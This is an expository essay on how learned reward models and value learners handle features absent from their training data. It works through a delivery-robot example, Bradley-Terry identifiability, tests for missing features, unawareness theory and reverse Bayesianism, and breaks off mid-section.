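# Extending learned values to features absent from the training data

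## Why training data cannot settle the value of an unseen feature

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their behavior, such as their choices, corrections and demonstrations. Engineers turned to it because writing a goal by hand works only in small, closed environments. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) contrast chess, where a programmer can assign 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position, with environments that have too many states to score one by one.

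The learned goal then steers behaviour. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which people's feedback trains a reward model, a network that scores outcomes, and its scores train a second system to act. An error in the scores becomes an error in what the second system does.

People can only give feedback on the situations in front of them. A feature, meaning any measurable property of the world on which the value of an outcome may depend, can be missing from all of those situations, or present without ever varying on its own. If it turns up later, the old feedback cannot determine how much it should count. The reason is algebraic, so collecting more feedback of the same kind does not help.

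### Learning a value from comparisons

The simplest value learner is linear. It describes each option x by a list of numbers φ(x), one per feature, and computes the option's value as the weighted sum w·φ(x). Each weight in w is the change in value per unit of its feature. For example, a delivery robot that values routes only by travel time, with a learned weight of −1 per minute, assigns a six-minute route a value of −6.

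The weights come from comparisons. A person looks at two routes and picks one, and the learner assumes that the picks follow the Bradley-Terry model:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(w·(φ(x) − φ(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. With a weight of −1 per minute, people pick a nine-minute route over a ten-minute one about 73% of the time, and a six-minute route over a nine-minute one about 95% of the time. Training looks for the weights that make people's actual picks most probable. A Bayesian version keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It multiplies a prior (the distribution before any data) by the likelihood (the probability of the observed picks under each candidate w) to get a posterior. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use this version to teach robot arms to carry cups and kitchen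 utensils past people and laptops.

People's inconsistency helps the learner. If people always picked the faster route, those who mind losing a minute a little would make the same choices as those who mind it a lot, and the learner could infer only that faster is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that noisy comparisons carry information about how much better one option is, while noiseless ones carry information only about the order. The Bradley-Terry model is therefore a fairly favorable setting for a value learner, but even there the data cannot settle the value of an unseen feature.

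### Where the likelihood is flat

Suppose an engineer now adds a second feature to the delivery robot's list, the number of seedlings a route crushes. In every training pair, neither route crushed any seedlings. The formula uses only differences between the two routes, so it multiplies the new weight, v, by 0 − 0 in every comparison. The probability of each recorded pick is therefore the same whether v is −5, 0 or +5.

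In symbols, let u stand for the old weights and let dᵢ be the difference in old features, chosen route minus rejected route, in pair i. The likelihood of all the picks together is

L(u, v) = ∏ σ(u·dᵢ + v·0) = ∏ σ(u·dᵢ)

and v has dropped out of it. If the prior treats the weights as independent, it factors into p(u) times q(v), and the posterior is proportional to

[p(u) ∏ σ(u·dᵢ)] × q(v)

The data appear only inside the square brackets. Summing over u leaves q(v), so the new weight's posterior equals its prior.

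Econometricians have known about this problem for decades. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) observes that a Bayesian can always analyse a model whose data fail to determine every parameter, provided the prior is proper, but that for some quantities the posterior will be the same as the prior. The same problem arises when Merker and her colleagues' robot asks people questions. If it asks a person to judge two motions by certain features alone, and the motions agree on those features, the answer carries no information.

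This conclusion depends partly on the assumption that the weights are independent. A designer could instead link them, for example by assuming that people who hate delays tend to care less about plants. Choices about minutes would then shift the belief about seedlings. But the link would be part of the prior, and no training pair would test it.

The result holds even if the feature varies across the training data, as long as it is equal *within* each pair. If half of the training pairs compared routes in the rain and the other half compared routes in dry weather, the data would still not determine the weight of rain, because both routes in each pair had the same weather. Adding more pairs of this kind would not help, since even a million would only multiply the likelihood by factors that do not contain v.

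### Constant, in lockstep, or missing from the list

*Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020) states that, in the linear model, unlimited comparisons identify the weights if and only if the feature differences between compared items span the whole feature space. With ten features, the differences must cover ten independent directions. If a feature is constant, the condition fails because every pair has a difference of zero in that feature.

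Training data also cannot settle the weight of a feature that always varies in proportion to another. Suppose every minute of driving uses two units of battery charge. The comparisons then fix only the weight on minutes plus twice the weight on charge, which here equals −1. A learner could assign −1 to minutes and 0 to charge, 0 to minutes and −0.5 to charge, or even +1 to minutes and −1 to charge, as though people enjoyed waiting and dreaded an empty battery. A learner that penalizes large weights, as many do to avoid overfitting, would settle on −0.2 and −0.4, but that split comes from the penalty rather than from people's choices.

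While time and charge stay in lockstep, all of these settings predict the same picks. But for a new downhill route that takes ten minutes and uses no charge, the four settings give values of −10, 0, +10 and −2.

A maze experiment shows this problem in a trained system. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a game in which a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Earlier researchers had found that if the cheese is always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learns to go to the corner and keeps going there when the cheese is elsewhere. Nait El Barj and Sautory had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare runs in mazes with the cheese in random places, trained a reward model on its preferences, and used that model to continue the mouse's training in the old mazes. They repeated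 this for ten settings of how far from the corner the cheese could be in those old mazes. The mouse did better on the test in seven of them, but it did no better when the cheese was always in the corner. The parallel is loose because the mouse learns a behaviour rather than values, but the result suggests that even a reward model trained on examples that separate the relevant features does little good in situations where those features always coincide.

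The data may also fail to show how much a feature matters even when the feature varies, just as if it had been constant. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table, concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and passes a laptop at many different distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have had no attention to spare for it. The paper multiplies each feature's weight by a number for the demonstrator's attention to that feature. When attention is near zero, every value of the weight gives nearly the same likelihood, so the data cannot distinguish indifference from inattention. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a related result for comparisons, showing that choice rates alone cannot separate what people value from what they attend to and what they choose by default. A Bayesian prior,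 a larger neural reward model or more passively collected samples cannot fix that on their own. The proof does not rule out a fix through added assumptions about attention or a different kind of data.

In the last case, the feature is not on the list φ, so it has no weight to be uncertain about and no prior. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) explains that the usual Bayesian method assumes the robot already has the relevant features and only needs to learn their weights. Two routes that agree on every listed feature get the same value, however much they differ otherwise, so the method in effect gives the missing feature a weight of zero without anyone having chosen it.

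Adding the feature to the list sometimes helps. If recordings of the training routes survive, an engineer can measure the new feature on them, and if it differed between the routes in some pairs, the old choices give evidence about its weight. For the seedlings, the measurement would be zero in every recording, so the learner would be back in the constant case.

### A score that nobody chose

Most current reward models are neural networks, which formally differ little from the linear learner. Van Roy replaces the weighted sum with the output of a network that has adjustable parameters, and tunes them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this procedure logistic regression on reward differences, and warns that the data do not fully determine the inferred score outside the cases they cover.

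With a linear learner, an engineer can see the gap because the list of features has an entry with no evidence behind it. A network takes in a whole image or text and returns a score that looks like any other, even if the input includes crushed seedlings. Many settings of its parameters give the same results on all the training pairs but score the seedlings differently. Which of these settings training ends on depends on the random starting point, the architecture and the details of the optimiser. For example, if the training routes that people liked ran through parks, green pixels may raise the score.

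The score for crushed seedlings could still be sensible, even though the comparisons never covered them. A reward model built from a large language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about gardens and damage, which may well lower the score. But then the score comes from that earlier text, which acts as the prior, and the comparisons neither supported nor corrected it. Whether such scores are good in practice has to be measured.

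### Unawareness is not a probability of zero

Economists and philosophers have a separate literature on unawareness, the condition of an agent whose reasoning leaves out a possibility altogether. Schipper (2012), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, describes it as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if the agent could factor it into the decision at hand without further evidence or reflection. By this definition, an agent can be unaware through absent-mindedness as well as through lacking a concept. The definition also applies to a robot without any claim about minds, since it depends on whether the robot's planner has a term for seedlings.

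Being unaware of an event is different from assigning it probability zero, even though an agent ignores the event in both cases. Li (2008) points out in *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* that anyone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of its negation, but no probability function can assign zero to both. In her example, an urn contains red, black and white balls, and a man named Alex is unaware of the red ones. Alex cannot bet on "red" or on "not red", but he can bet on "black or white", which is the same bet as "not red" under a description available to him.

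Schipper turns the symmetry into a test based on choices. Suppose a buyer is considering a firm that may face a costly lawsuit. Under one contract the buyer pays for the lawsuit, and under another the seller does. A buyer who is indifferent between these two might give the lawsuit a probability of zero. Under a third contract, the seller pays for the lawsuit but collects extra money from the buyer if no lawsuit comes. A buyer who rules the lawsuit out should dislike this contract, since the extra payment would be certain. Only a buyer who considers neither the lawsuit nor its absence would be indifferent among all three.

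A value learner also needs to distinguish a weight of zero from a missing weight. A weight of zero on crushed seedlings means that crushing a thousand is exactly as good as crushing none, while a missing weight leaves the value of crushing them unspecified.

### Refinement and expansion

Ordinary Bayesian learning works within a fixed set of possibilities. When an agent learns that A is true, it discards every possibility in which A is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This rule, called conditionalisation, requires the set to include possibilities in which A is true from the start. Awareness growth changes the set, so the old beliefs contain nothing to condition on.

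Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, use a trip to the cinema to explain the two ways the set of possibilities can change. You do not know which film is showing. It may be in French or German, and it may be a thriller or a comedy, which makes four possibilities. Then you remember that your French and German are poor, so your enjoyment will also depend on how difficult the language is. Refinement splits each of the four possibilities into a hard and an easy version, making eight. If you instead realise that the film could be a drama, expansion adds French drama and German drama to the original four, because that list was not exhaustive.

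Refinement makes the descriptions longer ("French, thriller, hard"), while expansion adds more descriptions of the old length. Counting possibilities does not distinguish them, because refinement would also produce six if difficulty mattered only for French films. *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2022) describes refinement as adding a new variable and expansion as adding a new value to a variable the agent already had.

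### The delivery robot's two routes

The robot from before, with its weight of −1 per minute, can choose between two routes. Route A takes 6 minutes with probability 0.75 and 10 minutes with probability 0.25, which averages 7 minutes, so its expected value is −7. Route B always takes 9 minutes and has a value of −9, so the robot takes route A. It then discovers that route A can crush seedlings, which no training route did.

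In work on the economics of unawareness, Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2020), in *Operationalizing Reverse Bayesianism*, distinguish between discovering a new act, a new consequence, and a new link between a known act and a known consequence, as when a familiar product turns out to cause a familiar injury. The robot's discovery is of the third kind if it already had a notion of crushed seedlings but had never connected it with route A, and of the second kind if it had no such notion.

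Whether the discovery is a refinement or an expansion depends on what the old −7 meant. Li gives a parallel case in which Bob bets on rain while unaware that there could be an earthquake. Bob may intend the bet to pay out on rain with or without an earthquake, which Li calls pure unawareness. Or he may be assuming, without noticing, that there will be no earthquake, which she calls partial unawareness. For the robot, "route A, 6 minutes" might cover every effect on plants, in which case the discovery refines it by splitting it in two. Or it might have meant "6 minutes and nothing crushed", in which case the crushing is a new outcome that expands the old set. The second reading seems more natural for the value, even if the first suits the travel times, because every route used to learn the weight of −1 left the seedlings alone.

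Either way, if the travel times stay the same, route A is worth −7 + p·v, where p is the probability that it crushes the seedlings and v is the value of crushing them, now treated as a single event. Route A is better than route B as long as p·v is above −2. If p is one in ten, the robot should keep to route A only if crushing the seedlings is less bad than a 20-minute delay.

That sum combines three questions that need different kinds of evidence. The size of p depends on wheels and garden beds, so observation can answer the first. Reverse Bayesianism, the best-known rule for revising probabilities when awareness grows, preserves the relative odds of the old possibilities, but as Chakravarty and colleagues point out, it leaves the probability of the new one open. The size of v depends on what people want, which no amount of driving will reveal. Most of the awareness literature offers little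 help with this question, and *Beyond Uncertainty* explicitly takes the agent's basic values as given. The third question is whether the −1 per minute should stay the same after the discovery, because a weight learned in a world without seedlings may have been a proxy for something else. Steele and Stefánsson's 2022 paper allows for probabilities and values to change together. Its simple formula sets today's value of an outcome to the average of the values the agent expects to have later. This holds only when the agent expects the probabilities to stay the same, and a robot that has just found seedlings under its wheels has no particular reason to expect that.

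## Noticing that a relevant feature is missing

When a feature is absent from the training data, the data can't determine its weight or show that it exists. The learner can only learn of the feature from later feedback, or suspect that something is missing because it expects any list of features to be incomplete.

Suppose the delivery robot moves to a neighborhood with gardens, where customers can choose between a nine-minute route along the street and a six-minute route through a bed of seedlings. With a weight of −1 per minute, the model gives a customer about a 5% chance of picking the slower route. If three customers in a row pick it, the model gave that outcome a probability of about one in 10,000. The learner could fit these choices with a positive weight on time, which would mean people enjoy delays, but that would make the earlier choices of faster routes improbable. If every setting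 of the known weights makes some of the feedback very improbable, either people are choosing carelessly or they care about a feature the model doesn't include.

### The misfit test

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) measure this kind of misfit numerically. In their model, a person who shows a robot how to move picks a motion x with probability proportional to e^(−β·C(x)). The cost C(x) is a weighted sum of the features the robot knows, and β measures how reliably the person picks low-cost motions. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β the person nearly always picks the lowest-cost motion.

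Most earlier methods fixed β in advance, but Bobu and her colleagues estimate it together with the weights. If the most probable β is below some threshold for every candidate weighting, the robot flags a possible missing feature. This works only if the weightings all have the same overall size, because doubling every weight and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged.

Estimating everything jointly is too slow while a person is pushing on a moving arm. For that case Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, use a shortcut based on effort. The robot works out how the push changed the features it knows, then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. The estimated reliability is

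β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, ‖u‖² is the squared size of a push, and k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push.

For example, suppose people can push an arm downwards or sideways, so k = 2, and its model's only feature is the cup's height above the table. Someone pushes with 3 units of force downwards and 4 units sideways, which gives a squared size of 9 + 16 = 25. Pushing straight down with 3 units would have lowered the cup just as far, with a squared size of 9. The difference is 16, so β̂ = 2/(2 × 16) = 0.0625. If the sideways force had been only half a unit, β̂ would have been 2/(2 × 0.25) = 4, which is 64 times as high.

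The first push makes little sense as a request to lower the cup. Perhaps the person wanted the cup further from their own body, and the robot does not measure that distance. A robot that treated every push as a valid correction would have learned to carry cups lower.

The robot also has to determine which values of β̂ count as low. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one feature each time they pushed a robot arm, such as the cup's angle or its distance from the table. They then computed β̂ for the same pushes using different lists of features for the robot. The estimates were significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was correcting, and close to zero when it did not. The robot can use these data to convert β̂ for a new push into a probability that the push concerns a feature on its list, and it changes its weights more when that probability is higher.

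In a study with another 12 participants, they compared this method with one that learns from every push at full strength. The new method kept the arm significantly closer to the desired motion when the relevant feature was missing from the robot's list, and the two methods did equally well when it was on the list. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task. That is about what one would expect, since the test keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but does not help it learn what the person meant.

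In a later system, described in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* by Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), the robot asks the person to teach it the missing feature when β̂ is below the threshold. It adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the earlier push it could not explain to adjust the weights.

### When the test misfires

The test cannot distinguish a missing feature from an accidental push. Someone who stumbles against the arm in the example above could produce the same push, and β̂ would again be 0.0625. More generally, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a mistaken model of how people act.

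One of their experiments shows how this can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. They asked 12 people to guide a robot arm from a shelf to a table while keeping a cup close to the table. The robot's model included this feature, but it added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole motion, so the ideal demonstration dropped to table height immediately and stayed there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, which looked more natural to them but which the robot interpreted as noise. The robot couldn't infer with confidence what a person wanted from a single demonstration, but it could infer the right weighting from all 12 together.

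The opposite error is more worrying because the robot gives no warning of it. In the same series of experiments, people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not on the robot's list. From one starting position, β was low for every weighting, as intended. From another, some of the motions that avoided the person also happened to avoid a laptop, and the distance to the laptop was on the list. The robot concluded with high confidence that these people wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants took a short path that ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low values of β. When the researchers combined all 12, confidence fell again, although protecting the laptop remained the most likely explanation by a small margin.

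This is the lockstep problem from the previous section, and only feedback from situations in which the two features come apart can expose it.

Noticing a missing feature gets harder as the model gets more flexible. If a model has three features and a handful of possible weightings, a strange demonstration is likely to fit none of the weightings. A large neural network probably has some setting that explains any single input, so Bobu and colleagues expect that detecting a gap in such a model will take many varied inputs that no one setting can explain together. Their experiments used only simple arm motions and a few features. For reward models, researchers more often look for inputs that differ from the training data, or for disagreement among several models, and later sections cover both methods.

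### Harm that nobody corrects

Every version of the misfit test depends on a person objecting. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects cases in which people noticed the problem only after deployment. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another in South Korea caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor.

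The main example is a self-driving car that passes all its safety tests, then drives through puddles at full speed and splashes pedestrians. This is optimal if the car is minimizing travel time. The passenger stays dry and has no reason to complain, and the pedestrians have no way to correct the car, so there is no correction from which to compute β̂.

A missing feature is easier to notice when it stops the system from doing its job. Self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road, because the cars' software did not include the fact that edging forward could startle the birds. The problem was obvious, and the developers later added that information. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that side effects are typically much harder to identify at design time when the system can still finish its task.

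Better sensors would only partly help. The delivery robot's camera could show crushed seedlings on every trip, and the robot would still have no information that anyone minds the damage. It could ask people for more feedback, but that is expensive, and their answers may be late, biased, or in terms that do not match the robot's own.

### How often to expect something new

A learner can also estimate how likely a surprise is before it happens. Statisticians have long studied this as the problem of discovering species. After a naturalist has caught T animals, what is the chance that the next one belongs to a species not yet seen? De Morgan's answer, given in 1838, was 1/(T + 1).

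Schipper (2022) explains the rule in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* with an imaginary urn that starts with one black ball. Drawing the black ball represents finding something new, and the agent puts it back along with a ball of a new color. If the agent draws a colored ball, it puts it back with another of the same color. After T draws the urn holds T colored balls and one black one, so the chance of drawing black is 1/(T + 1).

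De Morgan's rule has two well-known generalizations. Ewens's rule gives the black ball a weight of θ instead of 1. A rule due to Pitman and Zabell adds a second number, α, so that each discovery makes further discoveries more likely. Suppose the delivery company has logged 99 complaints about its robots, covering n different kinds. The table shows the chance that the next complaint is of a new kind for different values of n.

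| Rule | Formula | n = 10 | n = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan | 1/(T + 1) | 1% | 1% |
| Ewens, θ = 5 | θ/(T + θ) | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Pitman and Zabell, θ = 1, α = 0.5 | (αn + θ)/(T + θ) | 6% | 21% |

The last rule seems the most sensible here. Since the log has 40 kinds of complaint in 99 entries, many more kinds will probably appear, and the other two rules don't account for this.

Schipper's contribution is to show which betting behavior corresponds to each rule. If an agent that maximizes expected money follows De Morgan's rule, then after 99 complaints it is indifferent between $1 for certain and a ticket that pays $100 if the next complaint is of a new kind. An experimenter can also infer θ from an agent's bets. For example, an agent that follows Ewens's rule might see one item and then be offered a ticket that pays $1 if the second item is of a new kind. If it values the ticket at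 50 cents, its θ is 1, as in De Morgan's rule, and if it values the ticket at 80 cents, its θ is 4.

An agent can make these bets about things it cannot yet conceive of, because the bets don't specify what the new thing might be. But the rules assume that each item arrives in the same way as the last, so that the order of discoveries carries no information. Moving a product to a new market breaks that assumption. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the vacuum cleaner's trouble with hair emerged only after it reached Asia. A long log from American homes with no new problems would have made the risk look small. The log also contains only what somebody noticed and reported, so splashed pedestrians may never appear in it.

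### Testing whether a system represents a feature

An engineer who already suspects that seedlings matter can check whether the robot's planner has a term for them. The lawsuit contracts in the previous section relied on an unaware agent ignoring both an event and its absence. *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (Schipper, 2025) distinguishes this more sharply from giving the event probability zero. An agent that gives an event probability zero is certain it will not happen and would bet its entire wealth against it, whereas an unaware agent acts as if neither the event nor its complement could make any difference.

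The engineer could offer the robot a bonus of 5 for taking route A without crushing any seedlings. Before the discovery, the robot valued route A at −7. A planner that represents crushed seedlings but gives them probability zero will treat the bonus as certain and raise the value to −2. A planner with no term for crushed seedlings will leave the value at −7. A planner that is certain of crushing seedlings will also leave it at −7, but will raise it if the bonus is for crushing them instead. Only the planner with no term for crushed seedlings will ignore both bonuses.

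The engineer has to name the feature before running this test, so it can confirm a suspicion but not raise one.

### Putting a value on the unforeseeable

An agent can know that its list of possibilities may be incomplete without knowing what is missing. Economists call this awareness of unawareness. In one of Schipper's examples, an agent drawing balls from an urn assigns probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to "a new color". Karni and Vierø (2017) built a theory of choice for such agents, who hold beliefs about becoming aware of further outcomes.

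An agent's choices can keep it from discovering its mistakes. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates this with two stories. In the first, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras. Locals start breeding cobras for the bounty, many escape, and the number of snakes rises. The governor's model had predicted the opposite, so he has to revise it. In the second, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise without it. The sun always rises, as they expect. They could find out they are wrong only by skipping the ritual, but their belief gives them a strong reason not to.

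To give an agent some reason to look, the paper adds two quantities. The first, ξ(a), is the agent's estimate of the chance that action a will lead to something its current beliefs cannot explain. The second, v*, is its best guess at the value of learning something unforeseeable. For a single decision, the value of an action is then

ξ(a)·v* + (1 − ξ(a)) × (expected value under current beliefs)

Suppose the delivery robot can take either of two routes. Route B is worth −9 and holds no surprises. Route C takes ten minutes and goes through a park, which the robot has driven through nine times without incident. The paper doesn't specify how to set ξ, but De Morgan's rule would make it 1/10. Route C is then worth 0.1·v* − 9, so the robot chooses route C only if v* is above zero, the value of a delivery that takes no time.

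If the robot also had a predictable six-minute route, v* would have to exceed 30 for the robot to prefer route C. As Halpern and colleagues observe, the agent pursues novelty only when the options it understands are poor. Familiarity also raises the threshold for v*. After 99 uneventful trips through the park, ξ falls to 1/100, and v* would have to exceed 90 for the robot to prefer route C even to route B.

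v* is hard to choose. The paper treats it as the agent's subjective guess, and this single number has to cover both the possible benefit of finding a shortcut and the possible harm of flattening a flower bed. A very negative v* keeps the robot on familiar streets, where it may never learn about gardens, while a high v* leads it to enter the gardens to find out what happens.

The paper suggests that an agent can normally observe its own utility, as the governor can when the cobras multiply. A value learner like the delivery robot has the further problem that it cannot observe what people want in this way, so even if it discovered crushed seedlings on a trip, it would not know how much they matter to people.

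## Carrying old beliefs over to the larger set of possibilities

When the delivery robot discovers that taking route A can crush seedlings, it already has beliefs about travel times and a learned weight of −1 per minute. Most of what it learned probably still holds, so it has reason to keep these rather than start again. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) shows how an agent can add a new possibility while leaving the odds between the old ones unchanged. This theory largely determines the probabilities, but it does not constrain the value of the new outcome at all.

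### States built from acts and consequences

The model starts from a finite set F of acts an agent can choose and a finite set C of consequences the agent thinks could follow. A state of the world is a function from F to C, meaning that it assigns one consequence to every act. The set of all states is C^F, which has n^m members when there are m acts and n consequences.

Before the discovery, the robot has two acts, route A and route B, and three consequences, trips of 6, 9 and 10 minutes. This makes 3² = 9 conceivable states. But route A never takes 9 minutes and route B always does, so the robot gives probability zero to seven of them. It gives probability 0.75 to (6, 9), where route A takes 6 minutes and route B takes 9, and probability 0.25 to (10, 9). Karni and Vierø call these two states feasible and the other seven null. They define a state as null if the agent's choices never depend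 on what it would receive there.

Adding a new consequence, as described earlier, creates more states of the same length. If the robot adds "crushed seedlings" to C, the number of conceivable states rises from nine to 4² = 16. One of the new states is (crushed, 9), in which route A crushes the seedlings and route B takes its usual 9 minutes. For simplicity, all trips that crush seedlings count as the same consequence, however long they take.

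A new act refines the set of states by making each state longer. Suppose the robot instead learns of a third route, along a canal. Each state now lists consequences for three acts, so there are 3³ = 27 states, and the old state (6, 9) splits into (6, 9, 6), (6, 9, 9) and (6, 9, 10).

An agent may also discover that an act it already knew can lead to a consequence it already knew. In Karni and Vierø's example, doctors during the French attempt to build the Panama Canal stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The mosquitoes that carry yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about yellow fever but did not think the bowls could lead to it. This kind of discovery does not change the list of conceivable states, but it makes some null states feasible.

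### The consistency axiom

Karni and Vierø use bets to get from states to probabilities. A bet pays out a consequence, or a lottery over consequences, in each state. The two routes are bets in this sense, and so are artificial offers such as "a prize if route A takes 6 minutes". At every level of awareness, the agent ranks bets by expected utility, which is the sum over all states of the payout's utility times the state's probability.

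The assumption that connects the two levels of awareness is called awareness consistency. Suppose that two bets pay the same as each other in every new state. The agent should then rank them as it ranked the corresponding bets before the discovery. In symbols, let S be the set of old feasible states and S* the larger set. If f* = f and g* = g on S, and f* = g* on the new states, then

f ≽ g if and only if f* ≽* g*

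where ≽ means "is at least as good as" before the discovery and ≽* means the same afterwards.

For example, suppose one ticket pays $10 if route A takes 6 minutes, and another pays $10 if the route takes 10 minutes. The robot prefers the first ticket because 6 minutes is more likely. If both tickets pay nothing when seedlings get crushed, learning about the seedlings gives the robot no reason to switch. The axiom resembles the statistician Leonard Savage's principle that a choice between two options should not depend on the cases in which they pay the same.

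Let π and π* be the agent's probabilities before and after the discovery, and U and U* its utilities. From awareness consistency and the standard axioms of expected utility, it follows that

π*(s)/π*(s′) = π(s)/π(s′) for all old feasible states s and s′

U*(p) = U(p) for every lottery p over the old consequences

The equation for utilities holds after rescaling, because the zero and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.

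The ratio rule has a short proof. If two bets agree on the new states, those states add the same amount to both expected utilities, so the ranking after the discovery depends only on the sum of U(f(s))π*(s) over the old states. By the axiom, this ranking must match the old one, which used π in place of π*, for every such pair of bets. Only one set of probabilities can produce a given ranking, so on the old states π* must equal π times a constant, which is the total probability that the old states keep.

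Suppose the robot gives crushed seedlings a probability of 0.1. The old states share the remaining 0.9 in the ratio of 3 to 1, so (6, 9) gets 0.675 and (10, 9) gets 0.225. If the robot later learned that a fence protects the seedlings, ordinary conditionalisation would divide both numbers by 0.9 and restore the original probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism because conditionalisation undoes it in this way.

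Adding a new act does not shrink the old probabilities. The three versions of (6, 9) that appear with the canal route have a total probability of 0.75, and routes A and B are worth as much as before.

Karni and Vierø originally included a separate axiom, invariant risk preferences, which requires the agent to rank lotteries over old consequences as it did before. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) reports that Dominiak and Tserenjigmid later proved that this axiom follows from the others. An agent that accepts awareness consistency therefore cannot change how it trades off the old consequences. The robot was indifferent between a sure 9-minute trip and a lottery with a 25% chance of 6 minutes and a 75% chance of 10, and it must remain indifferent after it discovers the seedlings. Its weight of −1 per minute stays the same by assumption, and the next section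 looks at cases where it should change.

### What the rule leaves open

The theorem doesn't fix the total probability of the new states or the utility of the new consequence. Karni and Vierø acknowledge the gap in the probabilities but argue that ordinary Bayesianism has a similar gap, because it doesn't determine the prior. In Savage's theory, a person's prior comes from their preferences between bets, and the probability of a new event can come from such preferences too, once the person can consider bets on it.

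This defense is reasonable for a theory of how people choose, but it is less useful for a value learner, which must infer someone else's preferences without any record of choices that involve the new consequence.

Let u be the value of a trip that crushes the seedlings. Route A is then worth

0.675 × (−6) + 0.225 × (−10) + 0.1u = 0.9 × (−7) + 0.1u = −6.3 + 0.1u

and it beats route B, at −9, only if u is above −27. This agrees with the earlier threshold of −20 for the damage alone, since u also includes the trip itself.

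If p is the probability of crushing the seedlings, the general condition is u > −7 − 2/p. The threshold is −207 when p is 0.01 and −11 when p is 0.5. The ratio rule does not determine p or u, so the robot could rationally choose either route.

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, a comment on Karni and Vierø's paper, Chambers and Hayashi (2018) prove that the model permits arbitrary reversals in an agent's preferences over feasible acts when the agent discovers a new consequence. This holds even if an observer can work out exactly how the agent ranks the consequences.

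Suppose an observer knows that the robot considers crushed seedlings worse than a 10-minute trip. With p at 0.1, the robot keeps to route A if u is −20 and switches to route B if u is −30. Both values of u fit the ranking, so the observer cannot predict the choice from the ranking alone. The observer would also need to know p, because at u = −20 the robot takes route A if p is 0.1 and route B if p is 0.2.

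With more routes, the discovery could put them in any order. Let Vᵢ be the old value of route i, and suppose the new consequence has value u, lower than every Vᵢ. For each route, let tᵢ be any number between u and the lowest old value, so the tᵢ can be in any order. If route i leads to the new consequence with probability (Vᵢ − tᵢ)/(Vᵢ − u), and the probabilities of its other consequences shrink in proportion, its new value is tᵢ.

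The model makes predictions about bets that pay the same in all the new states, such as the two tickets on route A's travel time. An experimenter can offer people such bets, but a delivery company mostly sees its robots choose routes, and the model rules out very few of those choices.

Schipper replies that Chambers and Hayashi's criticism applies to the way Karni and Vierø build their states, not to reverse Bayesianism itself. Karni and Vierø define a state by what each act leads to, so discovering a new consequence adds states in which some act produces it, and the ratio rule doesn't limit how likely those new states are. One could instead describe states by facts such as the weather. If the robot thought rain twice as likely as snow, it could keep those odds after discovering the seedlings, whatever it then decided about the routes.

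The reply seems right about the ratio rule as a rule for probabilities. But the problem remains for a value learner, because a robot that describes the world by its weather still needs to know u before it can choose between routes A and B.

An agent that expected surprises has slightly more guidance. In Schipper's urn example, the agent had set aside a probability of 1/4 for "a new color". When a green ball turns up, the agent can divide that 1/4 between green and the colors it still hasn't seen, and leave the probabilities of red and blue unchanged. Schipper notes that this is a stronger property than Karni and Vierø's, which only requires red to stay twice as likely as blue. If the robot had reserved 0.1 for surprises on route A, this stronger rule would cap the probability of crushing seedlings at 0.1, but the robot would still have no value for u.

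### Act independence

When several acts can lead to the new consequence, the agent must assign more probabilities. Suppose route B turns out to pass a front garden, where the robot crushes seedlings with probability 0.2, compared with 0.1 on route A. Route A now has three possible outcomes (6 minutes, 10 minutes or crushed seedlings) and route B has two (9 minutes or crushed seedlings), which gives six feasible states. The ratio rule and the two new probabilities aren't enough to determine the probabilities of all six.

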